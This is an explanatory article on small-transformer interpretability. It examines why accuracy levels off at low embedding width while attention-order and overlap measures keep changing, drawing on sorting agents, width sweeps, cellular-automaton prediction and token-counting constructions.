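# Why accuracy can level off while internal representations keep improving in small transformers

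## What accuracy, width and internal representation mean

A transformer is a neural network that takes a sequence of symbols, or tokens, turns each one into a list of numbers (a vector), and combines those vectors to compute an output, usually a prediction of the next token. The length of each vector is the model's width, or embedding dimension, written d. Researchers train very small transformers on tasks with exact answers, such as sorting or addition. These models often reach perfect or nearly perfect accuracy at a low width. As width increases further, accuracy stays flat, but measurements of the numbers inside the models can keep changing.

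### One input through a two-dimensional transformer

In *Fully Interpretable Minimal Transformers*, Mahajne and Moldwin (2026) trained a one-layer transformer of width 2, so each token's vector is a point on a plane. The twelve tokens in its vocabulary are the whole numbers from 0 to 10 and a plus sign. After a plus sign, the next token must be the most recent even number in the sequence; after any other token, any token may follow. For example, the sequence 4 1 + 4 6 9 5 + must be followed by 6.

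The model looks up a learned vector x for each token and a learned vector p for each of the eight positions in its window, then adds them to get e = x + p. These vectors start at random points. By the end of training, the six even numbers are well separated at the top of the plane, the five odd numbers are clustered in the centre, and the plus sign is far from both groups. This layout fits the rule, since the model has to distinguish even numbers such as 4 and 6 to answer correctly but never has to distinguish odd numbers such as 5 and 9. The position vectors lie in order from the first position to the last, so the two 4s in the example start at slightly different points.

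Attention then moves information between positions. Three learned matrices turn each e into a query q, a key k and a value v, which here are also two-dimensional. For positions i and j, with j no later than i, the model computes a score q<sub>i</sub>·k<sub>j</sub>/√2. The softmax function converts all the scores for position i into positive weights that sum to 1, and position i receives the weighted average of the value vectors. In the trained model, a plus sign's query gives even numbers higher scores than odd ones, and later positions higher scores than earlier ones. The final plus sign in the example puts its largest weight on the 6, because the 9 and the 5 come later but are odd, and both 4s come earlier. The plus sign therefore receives a vector close to the 6's value vector.

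The model adds that vector to the plus sign's point, giving z = e + attention output, which moves the point across the plane. Mahajne and Moldwin mapped which token the rest of the network would predict from every possible z, and found that the lower half of the plane divides into zones, one for each even number. A plus sign starts in the lower half, so its initial position determines that the next token is an even number but not which one. Adding the attention output moves it into the zone for 6.

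Next a feed-forward layer, which treats each position separately, expands z to 32 numbers, sets the negative ones to zero, compresses the result back to two numbers and adds these to z. The last layer converts the resulting point into twelve logits, one raw score for each token in the vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the model's answer, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

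The drawing shows only the vectors of width 2, because the 32 numbers inside the feed-forward layer and the twelve logits do not fit on a plane. It therefore leaves out some of what happens between those vectors. It also shows only one trained model from one random start, and another run might place the same tokens elsewhere.

### Accuracy, loss and margin

Accuracy is the share of inputs for which the highest logit belongs to the correct answer. Mahajne and Moldwin report its complement, the rule error, which is the share of positions right after a plus sign where the model's top prediction is wrong. On batches of sequences held out from training, the rule error fell from about 90%, roughly the rate expected from guessing among twelve tokens, to near 0%. A window of eight tokens can take up to 12<sup>8</sup> forms, about 430 million, so "near 0%" is an estimate from a sample and does not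 rule out rare failures.

Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss, which is a different quantity from accuracy. The loss is usually cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token, averaged over the data. Loss can fall while accuracy barely changes. For about the first 7,500 of 20,000 training steps, the two-dimensional model's rule error hardly changed, but its loss fell because the model was learning how often each token occurs and how the plus sign differs from the numbers.

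Accuracy also misses changes in the logits when the model's answer stays correct. The margin for an input is the logit of the correct answer minus the highest logit among the wrong ones. Suppose the correct answer is 6 and the wrong answer with the highest logit is 4. One model gives them logits of 2.0 and 1.5, and a second gives them 9.0 and 1.5. The margins are 0.5 and 7.5, but accuracy counts both models as correct because it depends only on whether the margin is positive. Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026) use the same definition in *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, their study of overconfident networks, where a misclassified example has a negative margin.

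Loss, by contrast, keeps falling as the margin grows. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, point out that a network can classify every training example correctly, but by such tiny margins that its loss is almost as high as that of a network that gives every answer equal probability. An accuracy of 100% therefore leaves much undetermined about a model's outputs, let alone its internals.

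### Width and capacity

Capacity means how much a model could represent or compute. Width limits capacity because a model has to fit all its distinctions between tokens into d coordinates, but width is only one of several partial measures of it. For example, going by its layer sizes, the two-dimensional model has about 250 parameters, or learned numbers, and about 160 of them are in the feed-forward layer, whose inner size is chosen separately from the width.

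Researchers can measure capacity directly on tasks that only require memorisation. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026) defines capacity as the size of the largest set of facts that a model memorises completely. The researchers trained one-layer transformers on random facts and searched for the smallest width that allowed perfect recall. That width grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. Their fitted curve gives a width of about 3 for 45 facts and about 20 for 49,920.

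Two models of equal width can differ greatly in what they can store. In the same experiments, Basareh and colleagues held the number of facts at 9,216 and changed only their make-up, and the width needed ranged from 6 to about 46. Width 6 was enough for data with 9,216 entities and one kind of relation. The reason may be that each entity has its own learned vector, so even at width 6 the table of vectors alone holds about 55,000 numbers. With 96 entities and 96 relations, a model of width 45 has a table of fewer than 9,000 numbers.

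Parameter count and numerical precision are no better as single measures. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated that GPT-style transformers store about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision from 16 to 32 bits raised their average estimate only from 3.51 to 3.83.

### Representation, mechanism and seed

A model's internal representation of an input is the pattern of internal numbers it produces for that input, namely embeddings, attention weights and hidden vectors. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) ties the term to the structure of a network's intermediate computations. The mechanism is the algorithm the model carries out with those numbers. For the final plus sign in the example above, the representation is its successive points on the plane and its attention weights. The mechanism is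 to find the latest even number and copy its value vector, which puts the plus sign's point in the right zone.

What a model represents does not always show how it computes its answer. In *Represented Is Not Computed*, Darade and Thorat (2026) trained transformers to extract one digit of a number N written in base B, where D gives the position of the digit. The textbook solution divides N by B<sup>D</sup>, rounds down and takes the remainder modulo B. The models answered an average of 99.83% of held-out questions correctly over three runs. A probe, which is a simple regression fitted to the models' internal vectors, could recover the quotient N/B<sup>D</sup> almost perfectly at the token for D.

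Darade and Thorat then replaced what the answer positions read from that token with what they read from it in another question. If the other question differed only in N or only in B, every answer stayed the same, even though the quotient depends on both. If it differed only in D, 99.84% of answers switched to those of the other question. The quotient could be read from the token, but the answer positions were not using it by that route. Solving a task, representing a quantity and using that quantity are separate things, and accuracy measures only the first.

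Identical output also doesn't imply similar internals. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compared small networks that draw the same picture, some evolved through an open-ended search and others trained by standard methods. Their internal organisation differed radically. The essay argues for distinguishing a representation that is adequate for a task from an ideal one. These image networks were far simpler than transformers, so the comparison shows that such a gap can exist but not how large it is in other networks.

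Some differences between models come only from the seed, which sets the random numbers that training starts from. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, trained three one-layer transformers of width 64 from different seeds to predict a random process with four states. All three came close to the best possible accuracy, though their weights were almost unrelated. Each model relied on just three of its 64 dimensions. Removing those three reduced accuracy to chance, while keeping only those three preserved accuracy. Any comparison between a narrow model and a wide one needs several seeds at each width to separate the effect of width from the effect of the seed.

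### Why toy tasks suit the question

A toy algorithmic task is a small artificial problem in which an exact rule determines the correct answer for every input. Standard examples include sorting, counting and modular addition (adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number). The plus-sign rule is another example.

Such tasks often allow an experimenter to list every input. Six different numbers have 720 possible orders and eight have 40,320, so a computer can test a sorting model on all of them, and the measured accuracy has no sampling error. Testing every input is not practical for every toy task. In *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) note that adding two five-digit numbers already gives 10<sup>10</sup> different questions. They tested each of their models on a million.

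The other attraction is that the right intermediate quantities are known in advance. A sorting procedure has to compare the sizes of its items, and column addition has to track carries. An investigator can look for those quantities inside the model and score the results, which is rarely possible for a model that writes essays. However, Quirke and colleagues caution that a trained model may follow a different valid algorithm from the one a person would write down. Among their own addition models, every accurate one they examined used the same underlying algorithm, but the attention units that carried out each part varied from model to model.

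### The claim and the standards for judging it

*Higher Embedding Dimension Creates a Stronger World Model* (Bhalla, Fan and colleagues, 2025) claims that on a simple exact task, accuracy stops rising at a small width while the model's internal representation keeps improving as width increases. Its evidence comes from small sorting transformers, whose accuracy levelled off before a measure of how well they encoded order. The claim combines two statements that need separate evidence, because either could be true without the other. The first is that beyond some saturation width, under a given training procedure, accuracy no longer rises. The second is that beyond that same width, something measurable inside the model continues to change. Even if both are true, the change may come from how the measure behaves at larger widths, or the representation may change without improving.

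One way to judge whether internal representations have improved is to measure how closely they match a known structure. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan did this for modular addition, scoring how much of the variation in a network's hidden layer depends only on the sum of the two inputs. In 20 runs of a network with 512 hidden units, over a period of training chosen in advance, the score rose from about 0.02 to 0.12 while every training answer stayed correct and the training loss varied by less than 8%. This shows that internal representations can change with more training even when training accuracy and loss change little, but it doesn't test the effect of width, which was fixed. For one closely related type of network, the solution with the largest possible margin scores only 0.4, so a good solution doesn't always match the expected structure perfectly.

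A different standard is agreement across seeds, because a structure that independent runs all arrive at is less likely to be an accident. Whether runs agree can depend on how one compares them. Schiffman's three models looked unrelated when he compared the directions of their three-dimensional cores, which overlapped by only 0.02 to 0.04 on a scale where 1 means identical. When he allowed for a change of coordinates, the correlation between the cores was close to 0.99. Agreement alone also does not show that a structure is good, since several runs can settle on the same poor shortcut.

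The most practical standard is better behaviour on new inputs. In the modular-addition runs, accuracy on held-out pairs climbed from zero to above 90% while training accuracy stayed at 100%, so the internal change coincided with an improvement that a user would notice. If an experimenter has listed every possible input to a task and the model answers them all correctly, the task has no new inputs left to test. A test by this standard then has to go beyond the task, for example to longer sequences, altered inputs or a related task that the model must learn next.

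## Sorting agents whose accuracy levels off before their order encoding does

Bhalla and colleagues trained 475 small transformers, with widths from 2 to 128, to sort lists of six or eight different numbers. Each transformer acts as an agent, choosing one swap at a time. It receives a list such as 3 1 6 2 5 4, picks two neighbouring numbers to swap, receives the new list and picks again, until the numbers are in ascending order. Bubble sort, a standard textbook method, also sorts by swapping neighbours.

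### The network and its training

These networks resemble the plus-sign model described earlier, but they have no feed-forward layer. They have a single attention head, which is one set of query, key and value matrices. Each position attends only to itself and earlier ones, so only the last position can draw on the whole list. The network reduces the list to one vector. One linear layer uses that vector to score the possible swaps, and another uses it to estimate the reward still to come. The tokens have no built-in numerical meaning, so the network has to learn from experience that 3 comes before 4. The width sets the length of the token, query and key vectors, so a wider agent also has a larger attention mechanism.

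The agents learned through Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that makes rewarded actions more likely and limits how far each update can change the agent's behaviour. A swap that completed the sort earned a reward of +1, and every other swap earned −0.001. An attempt ended when the list was in order or after 1,000 swaps. Agents sorting lists of length 6 trained for 1 million or 10 million steps, and those sorting lists of length 8 trained for 2 million or 10 million. Each of these four combinations of length and training time had about 119 agents on average, covering all the widths and seeds.

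### Three measures on one list

*Sorting accuracy* is the share of lists, out of all 720 or 40,320 possible orders, for which the agent picks a correct swap. An inversion is a pair of numbers in the wrong order, whether or not they are neighbours. The list 3 1 6 2 5 4 has six: 3 comes before 1 and 2, 6 comes before 2, 5 and 4, and 5 comes before 4. Swapping two neighbours changes the order of only that pair, so it adds or removes exactly one inversion. The list therefore needs at least six swaps. A swap is correct if it removes an inversion, which happens when the number on the left is larger than the one on the right before the swap. An agent with 100% accuracy sorts every list in the fewest possible swaps.

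The *non-inversion share* measures how well the network's attention reflects the order of the numbers. It uses the last row of the attention matrix, which holds the weights that the last position gives to each position in the list. Suppose an agent gives a weight of 0.05 to the token 1, 0.14 to 2, 0.11 to 3, 0.19 to 4, 0.23 to 5 and 0.28 to 6. These weights put every pair except 2 and 3 in the correct order, which is 14 of the 15 pairs, so the non-inversion share is 93%.

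The last measure tests the rule of swapping the two neighbours with the largest drop in attention weight from left to right. For the same list and weights, the five possible swaps rank as follows.

| Neighbours | Drop in weight | Rank | Correct swap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 1 | 0.11 − 0.05 = 0.06 | 2 | yes |
| 1 6 | 0.05 − 0.28 = −0.23 | 5 | no |
| 6 2 | 0.28 − 0.14 = 0.14 | 1 | yes |
| 2 5 | 0.14 − 0.23 = −0.09 | 4 | no |
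| 5 4 | 0.23 − 0.19 = 0.04 | 3 | yes |

The *top-1 share* is how often the agent's actual swap ranks first, and the *top-2 share* is how often it ranks first or second. Swapping 5 and 4 here is a correct move, but it counts toward neither share.

Such a network could apply the rule in two steps. First, attention gives the last position a weighted sum of the value vectors, which carry information about position. The linear layer can then score the swap of positions 3 and 4 by subtracting position 4's contribution to that sum from position 3's.

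The last row is a sensible place to look for the order because a one-layer network has to use unequal attention weights to distinguish one order from another. Every list of six contains the same six tokens and the same six positions, so if the last position weighted them all equally, it would receive the same total whatever the order.

It is unclear whether Bhalla and colleagues define the attention weights before or after softmax. Their formula uses the raw scores, but they describe the weights as values between 0 and 1, which fits the weights after softmax. Softmax keeps the scores in the same order, so the non-inversion share is the same either way. The top-1 and top-2 shares may differ, because softmax stretches gaps between high scores more than gaps between low ones and can change which drop is largest.

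### What happened as width grew

For agents trained on length-6 lists for 10 million steps, average accuracy levelled off at a width of around 6. Among all the length-6 agents wider than 16, 99.2% chose a correct swap on every list. The non-inversion share was close to 50%, the chance level, at the smallest widths. It kept rising until a width of about 30, where it levelled off at 87%, or about 13 of the 15 pairs in the correct order.

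Length 8 was much harder. Only 37.4% of agents wider than 16 reached 100% accuracy, and the rest often stayed far below it. Longer training raised average accuracy from 74.3% after 2 million steps to 90.7% after 10 million. It did not help at length 6, where the average was 96.7% after 1 million steps and 95.5% after 10 million. Some of the shortfall at length 8 therefore probably came from too little training rather than too little width.

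Among the accurate length-8 agents, the non-inversion share also rose with width up to about 30, then levelled off at 78%, which leaves about 6 of the 28 pairs wrong. (The graph's caption gives a slightly higher figure, over 80% for both lengths.) The less accurate agents reached only 57%.

The top-1 and top-2 shares also rose until a width of about 30. Their averages over the accurate agents look high, but they should be compared with a baseline, because an agent that always picks at random among the correct swaps will often match the rule by luck. The baselines in the table below come from counting the out-of-order neighbours in every unsorted list, assuming the attention weights are in perfect order.

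| | Length 6 | Length 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Top-1 share, accurate agents | 76.2% | 76.8% |
| Top-1 share, random correct swaps | 45% | 31% |
| Top-2 share, accurate agents | 94.0% | 92.5% |
| Top-2 share, random correct swaps | 82% | 61% |

Half of the 719 unsorted lists of six have only one or two pairs of neighbours out of order, and on those lists every correct swap counts towards the top-2 share, so the 94% top-2 share at length 6 is weak evidence for the rule. The top-1 shares are much stronger evidence, particularly at length 8, where they are more than twice the baseline. The agents' real attention weights were not in perfect order, so the true baselines are probably somewhat lower.

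Across all the agents, the non-inversion share and the top-1 share had an r² of 0.56, so a straight-line fit on one accounts for 56% of the variation in the other. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that either measure could stand in for the other. But this r² includes the inaccurate agents, which score low on both order and top-2 share, so the link may be weaker among accurate agents alone.

### Local comparison is enough for full accuracy

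An agent can sort perfectly by comparing neighbours. In 3 1 6 2 5 4, the neighbouring pairs 3 1, 6 2 and 5 4 are out of order. Swapping any of them removes one of the six inversions, so all three swaps are equally good. An agent that always swaps the leftmost such pair goes to 1 3 6 2 5 4, then 1 3 2 6 5 4, then 1 2 3 6 5 4, and finishes after three more swaps. It never has to work out where a number belongs in the final list, or compare numbers that are far apart.

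The reward gives agents no reason to learn more than comparing neighbours, because an agent that does only this already takes the shortest route and collects the largest possible reward. Bhalla and colleagues describe the reward as encouraging agents to sort the list eventually, not necessarily by the shortest route. But their settings slightly favour shorter routes, because each swap subtracts 0.001 from the reward and each step of delay reduces the value of later rewards by 1%. Sorting this list in six swaps is worth about 0.946 at the start, compared with about 0.925 for eight.

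The agent does have to learn the order of the values themselves. In the list 1 5 2 3 4 6, the only correct swap is 5 and 2, so an agent that had not learned that 5 is larger than 2 would fail. Such a list exists for every pair of values, so a fully accurate length-6 agent must respond correctly to all 15 pairs. In principle, it could store 15 separate comparisons instead of a single scale from 1 to 6.

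*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves a related result but defines a world model more strictly, as knowledge of how likely each action is to lead to each new state. An agent that looks only one step ahead can act optimally without that knowledge, and only agents that pursue goals with several sub-goals over many steps need it. Sorting by adjacent swaps takes many steps, but the agent can choose each swap well without planning the next. The theorem does not cover encodings of order, and Bhalla and colleagues use "world model" more loosely, for a representation that captures the essential properties of the environment's state. Still, both arguments are reasons not to infer a world model from good performance on a task that an agent can solve one step at a time.

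This network may find it hard to sort tokens without placing them on some kind of scale. With one attention layer and no feed-forward layer, it mostly adds up separate contributions from each token and has no obvious place to store a table of pairwise comparisons. To compare 5 with 2, it probably has to assign a number to each and subtract. If so, narrow agents with full accuracy also encode order, and we need to explain why the non-inversion share fails to detect it.

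### The proposed rule does not explain every swap

Bhalla and colleagues propose that the ordered attention weights and the largest-drop rule together form a simple circuit for sorting. This circuit is incomplete, because in their own results accurate agents chose differently from the rule in almost a quarter of cases, and nearly all of those choices were correct.

The average of 87% supports the same conclusion. An agent that places the six values on a fixed scale, but reverses 2 and 3 and also 4 and 5, would put 13 of the 15 pairs in the right order, which is 87%. In the list 1 3 2 4 5 6, the only correct swap is 3 and 2. The agent's scale places 3 below 2, so it detects no drop there, but it detects one from 4 to 5. The rule then swaps 4 and 5, which makes the list worse.

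Changing the spacing of the scale does not help, and every other fixed scale with exactly two pairs reversed also fails on at least one list. A single reversed pair can be harmless if the two values have almost the same position on the scale. A typical agent with full accuracy must therefore do more than apply the largest-drop rule to a fixed scale.

Such errors would be rare. If the values are evenly spaced, the agent in this example can make errors on at most 31 of the 719 unsorted lists, so its accuracy would be at least 95.7%. Some of the reported averages cover agents with "near-perfect" accuracy, and a few of those agents might follow the simple rule with a flawed scale, but agents with exactly 100% accuracy cannot.

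The real attention weight given to each number varies from list to list. Bhalla and colleagues plotted this variation for two agents. In both, the average weight rose steadily from the smallest number to the largest. The weights varied little around those averages in the agent with the fewest inversions. They varied much more in a randomly chosen accurate agent, so they were more often in the wrong order on a given list. These errors do no harm if they involve numbers that are not neighbours, or if another part of the network corrects them.

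### A low score can hide a good encoding

Position could cause this kind of variation. Each token's vector includes its position, so its attention score depends on both its position and its value. Suppose each raw score is the token's position in the list plus a tenth of its value. For 3 1 6 2 5 4, the scores are 1.3, 2.1, 3.6, 4.2, 5.5 and 6.4. The scores rise from left to right in every list, because one step in position changes the score more than any difference in value. Averaged over all lists, the non-inversion share is exactly 50%.

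The scores still contain the full order of the list. Subtracting 1 from the first score, 2 from the second and so on leaves 0.3, 0.1, 0.6, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4, which match the list perfectly. The network can make an equivalent correction. Softmax turns the position part of each score into a fixed multiplying factor for that position, and the linear layer can cancel that factor when it compares neighbours. This agent would sort every list correctly using a complete scale of values in the row being measured, but its score on the measure would be no better than chance.

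This is a constructed example, and nobody has shown that the narrow agents work this way, but it is a plausible explanation for the rising curve. In a few dimensions, a query that picks out token values will tend to pick up their positions as well, and more width leaves more room to keep the two apart. Width would then change how well the agent separates value from position, not how much information the agent holds about the order.

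As defined, the non-inversion share also depends on the direction of the scale. An agent whose weights fall steadily from 1 to 6 scores 0%, although a reversed scale is just as useful for sorting. Bhalla and colleagues write that agents chose swaps by "the most positive or most negative difference" in attention weight, which suggests that both directions may have occurred. An average near 50% could then come partly from agents with good encodings that run in opposite directions.

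Narrow agents might also sort by some other mechanism. The measure was designed to detect one particular circuit, so a rising score shows that wider agents fit the description of that circuit better, but not necessarily that they represent the list better. According to the abstract in the NeurIPS 2025 listing, model size improves interpretability, while a revised version refers to "representation quality". The measurements support the first wording more directly because they record how well a simple human explanation predicts the network's internals and choices.

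### The "local greedy trap"

Bhalla and colleagues attribute the failures of low-width agents to what they call the local greedy trap. An agent in this trap swaps the most obviously wrong pair of neighbours because it does not take into account that fixing a global disorder can require temporarily putting more neighbours out of order. They take this as a sign that the agent lacks a coherent representation of the whole order. They report that the trap becomes less common as width grows, but give no frequencies.

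The number of out-of-order neighbours can rise on the way to a sorted list. In 3 4 1 2, only one pair of neighbours is out of order, 4 and 1. Swapping them gives 3 1 4 2, which has two out-of-order pairs of neighbours, but the total number of inversions has fallen from four to three. A rule that compares only neighbours makes this swap because no other neighbours are out of order. It continues to 1 3 4 2, then 1 3 2 4 and 1 2 3 4, using the minimum of four swaps.

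Swapping two neighbours that are out of order always counts as correct under the study's definition of accuracy, so the trap as described cannot cause an error. An agent that tried to minimise the number of out-of-order neighbouring pairs would have trouble with 3 4 1 2, because all three possible swaps raise that number from one to two. That trouble would come from using a poor measure of progress. A simpler explanation for the failures at low width is that the agents misjudge some comparisons between neighbours, which is also a local failure.

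### What the study leaves untested

The study contains no causal intervention, so it doesn't establish whether the agents use the order of the attention weights in the last row in the way proposed. The match between weights and swaps could partly reflect some other quantity that drives both. This concern is realistic, because Darade and Thorat's digit-extraction models encoded a quotient that their answer positions did not read. It is smaller here, because in a one-layer network information about the list has to pass through the last row. A direct test would change the weights in that row, for example by exchanging those of 6 and 1, and check whether the agent's choice of swap changes as the rule predicts.

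The length-8 result is also limited because its curve covers only agents with near-perfect accuracy, and well over half of the agents wider than 16 fell short of 100%. Selecting accurate agents makes it possible to test whether equally accurate networks differ internally, but it holds accuracy constant, so this curve cannot also show that accuracy levels off first. The selection may also remove a different share of agents at each width, leaving groups that differ in more than width. The evidence for separate levelling-off points comes mainly from length 6, where nearly all agents above width 16 were accurate.

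Bhalla and colleagues studied only adjacent swaps and single-head networks of one or two layers, and they say limited computing power kept them from testing more list lengths or longer training. They describe their findings as evidence of a general trend rather than an exhaustive characterisation, and say the differences between list lengths 6 and 8 need more investigation. They also suggest that better-ordered representations may transfer more easily to longer lists or be more robust to noise, but they did not test either idea.

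The study appears to have no published replication or reply as of October 2026. The closest later work is *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues, 2026). Its networks had two attention layers and no position vectors, and learned to write out a list of 16 numbers in sorted order, one number at a time. The researchers trained them on correct answers instead of by reinforcement learning. All the networks they compared sorted such lists almost perfectly, but removing the second attention layer had no effect on some and reduced the accuracy of others to almost zero.

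Width changed how often each type appeared. Of the 70 networks trained at each width, all those of width 32 depended on the second layer, and none of width 80 did. The two types were about equally common at widths of 60 to 62. A measure of order in only one of those layers could therefore rise or fall with width as one algorithm became more common than the other, while accuracy stayed the same. In these single-head networks, the type more common at greater widths was also the one that failed on lists longer than those in training.

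## Finding the smallest width that gives perfect accuracy

Accuracy levelled off at a width of about 6 for the agents that sorted lists of six numbers. Experimenters find a saturation width like this by running a width sweep, in which they train models at many widths, with several seeds per width, and test them all the same way.

### How to run a width sweep

The sweep should include many small widths, because accuracy on toy tasks usually changes there. *Counting in Small Transformers* (Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová, 2024) used widths of 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 12, 16, 23, 32, 45, 64, 91 and 128. A grid of 16, 32, 48 and 64 would miss every change below 16. A second sweep can test every whole-number width around the point where accuracy rises.

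Everything except width should stay the same, including the number of layers, the training data and the number of training steps. Many transformer programs set the inner size of the feed-forward layer to four times the width, so changing the width also changes the number of hidden units. Behrens and colleagues varied width and the number of hidden units separately, using the same 14 values for each and five runs per combination, for a total of 980 models for each type of attention they compared.

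Small models often either solve a toy task or fail at it, as the length-8 sorting agents did, so the mean over such runs may not match any of them. The experimenter should therefore decide in advance what counts as success, for example no errors on the test, and report the fraction of runs that succeed alongside the mean. It also helps to report the smallest width at which any run succeeds and the smallest at which the success fraction levels off. Between those widths, the model is wide enough for the task but training is unreliable.

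An experimenter who trains with only a few seeds can miss rare successes. If one run in ten succeeds at some width, all five runs in a set of five will fail 59% of the time, and a 95% chance of seeing at least one success requires 29 runs. Three successes in three runs are also weak evidence of reliability, since a procedure that works only 37% of the time will succeed three times in a row about 5% of the time. Before calling a width too small, the experimenter should also rerun the failures with more training steps and a different learning rate.

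### Accuracy can fall as width rises

In Guo and Liu's *Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?* (2026), accuracy did not rise steadily with width, although they had predicted that it would. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all change according to the same rule. Theirs had 8 × 8 cells, each black or white, and a cell's next state depended on its current state and its number of black neighbours. The model was given eight successive frames and had to predict the next eight. A prediction counted as exact only if all 512 cells were right. The test used rules that had not appeared in training, so the model had to infer each rule from the frames.

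| Width | Layers | Exact continuations in three runs | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 2 | 17.9%, 28.6%, 31.2% | 25.8% |
| 128 | 4 | 92.6%, 76.5%, 87.8% | 85.6% |
| 192 | 6 | 49.0%, 4.1%, 58.9% | 37.3% |
| 256 | 8 | 4.1%, 84.8%, 69.3% | 52.7% |

A model that ignores the evidence in the frames scores 4.1%. Runs either rose above this score early in training or stayed there, and one run in three stayed there at each of the two largest widths, 192 and 256. Those runs explain only part of the drop in mean accuracy, because without them the means at these widths would be about 54% and 77%, still below the mean at width 128.

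Longer training had mixed effects. With five times as many steps, one seed at width 192 improved from 49% to 88% accuracy. At width 256, a seed that had reached 85% in the shorter run stayed near the floor in the longer one, so the seed alone does not determine whether a run succeeds.

The wider models also had more layers, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of width. In a one-seed check at width 64, increasing the layers from two to six raised exact continuations from 21% to 66%, though this check used rules from the training set. Three seeds per width are also few for such variable results. It is safe to conclude that researchers should not stop a sweep at the first width where accuracy falls, or assume that every width above a successful one will also succeed.

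The same models' accuracy saturates at a different width on an easier version of the task. When Guo and Liu trained and tested them on a single known rule, Conway's Game of Life, every run at every width was perfectly accurate, so accuracy had saturated by width 64, the smallest they tried. No width reached 100% on unseen rules.

The input encoding mattered even more. When each token also carried the previous-frame states of its cell and the eight cells around it, the width-64 model's accuracy on unseen rules rose from 25.8% to 99.9%. The change added only about 700 parameters to the original 166,000.

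The choice of score can also make a model look saturated when it is not. If a model predicts 99.9% of single cells correctly and its errors are independent, it will get about 40% of the 512-cell continuations wrong. Single-cell accuracy would then be almost flat near its maximum, while the share of exactly correct continuations could still rise from about 60% to 100%.

### Two ways to count tokens

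A sweep shows the width at which accuracy saturates, but not why it saturates there. Behrens and colleagues studied a counting task simple enough to calculate how much width certain solutions need. For each position in a sequence, the model outputs how often that position's token occurs in the whole sequence. For A B D D B B, the correct output is 1 3 2 2 3 3. Their main experiments used sequences of length L = 10 and an alphabet of T = 32 tokens.

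The models had one attention layer and a feed-forward layer with p hidden units. They had no position vectors, because token order does not affect the counts. At each position, the model takes a weighted sum of the token vectors in the sequence and adds the position's own token vector. If the width d is at least T, all the token vectors can have length 1 and be at right angles to each other, so every overlap is zero.

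*Relation-based counting* compares tokens in the attention layer. In one version, the sequence starts with a special token whose vector is the sum of all the token vectors in the alphabet. Without softmax, the attention weight can be the dot product of two vectors. It is 1 between equal tokens, 0 between different tokens, and 1 between any token and the special token.

Suppose the alphabet in the example is A, B, C and D. A position that holds B collects three copies of B's vector and one copy of the special vector, then adds its own copy of B. A hidden unit takes the dot product of this sum with the special vector. The three copies of B contribute 3, the special vector contributes 4 (one for each letter in the alphabet) and the position's own copy contributes 1, for a result of 8. A position that holds D gets 7, and one that holds A gets 6. The result rises by one for each additional occurrence,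 so a single hidden unit is enough however large the alphabet is.

*Inventory-based counting* compares tokens in the feed-forward layer. Attention can average the whole sequence, so every position in the example receives one sixth of A's vector, three sixths of B's and two sixths of D's. A position that holds B then adds its own vector, which raises the amount of B from 0.5 to 1.5. The feed-forward layer has one hidden unit for each token in the alphabet. Each unit measures the amount of its own token, subtracts 1 and replaces any negative result with zero. Only B's unit has a positive output, 0.5, and multiplying it by the sequence length, 6, gives the correct count of 3. This method needs at least T hidden units.

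Without softmax, dot-product attention can also do relation-based counting without the special token, if all the token vectors share a common component. This doesn't work with softmax, because the attention weights sum to 1, so the shared component always has a total weight of 1 regardless of the counts. Consistent with this, trained softmax models with one hidden unit and no special token failed. A small change in the attention layer can therefore change how large the feed-forward layer has to be.

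### How many dimensions 32 tokens need

If the width is below 32, the vectors for 32 tokens cannot all be at right angles, and at least some pairs must overlap. The Welch bound gives the smallest possible value for the largest overlap, ignoring its sign, among T unit vectors in d dimensions:

√((T − d) / (d(T − 1)))

Overlaps add errors to a count, but counts are whole numbers, so the model can still answer correctly if the errors are too small to turn one count into another.

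In inventory-based counting with dot-product attention, no softmax and 32 hidden units, attention at a position that holds B gives each A a weight equal to the overlap between the vectors for A and B. B's hidden unit then measures how far A's vector points in B's direction, which is the same overlap. Each A therefore adds the square of the overlap to B's count.

Let M be the largest overlap between any two tokens. In a sequence of ten, a token that occurs k times gets a reading between k and k + (10 − k)M². The ranges for neighbouring counts stay separate if (10 − k)M² is less than 1. The hardest case is a token that occurs once, because nine other tokens can add errors. To keep 9M² below 1, M must be below 1/3. The errors always increase the count, which is consistent with the narrower trained models' tendency to overcount.

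The table below assumes that the vectors reach the Welch bound. Its last column gives the highest reading that a token occurring once could produce under that assumption. This reading has to stay below 2.

| Width | Smallest possible value of M | Highest reading for a count of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.339 | 2.04 |
| 8 | 0.311 | 1.87 |
| 12 | 0.232 | 1.48 |
| 24 | 0.104 | 1.10 |
| 32 | 0 | 1.00 |

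Width 8 is the smallest that satisfies the bound. (Behrens and colleagues give 7, but their formula yields 7.2, which rounds up to 8.) The bound does not guarantee that vectors with so little overlap exist. Vectors can reach it only if every pair overlaps by the same amount, and in eight dimensions at most 28 vectors can do that. The model that Behrens and colleagues built has a width of 12 and a largest overlap of 0.299. A token that occurs once gets a reading of at most 1.80 in this model, so the model never confuses it with a token that occurs twice.

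This type of model can count perfectly at every width from 12 up, because a wider model can leave the extra coordinates at zero. Between widths 12 and 32, the best possible accuracy stays at 100% while the smallest possible overlap falls from 0.232 to 0. Less overlap can still lower the loss by widening the gaps between counts. Accuracy can therefore level off at a small width while overlap can still decrease.

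The calculation concerns what the model can represent, which training may not find. The best trained models of this type reached 100% accuracy with a single hidden unit and a width of at least 32, but about 99% with 32 hidden units.

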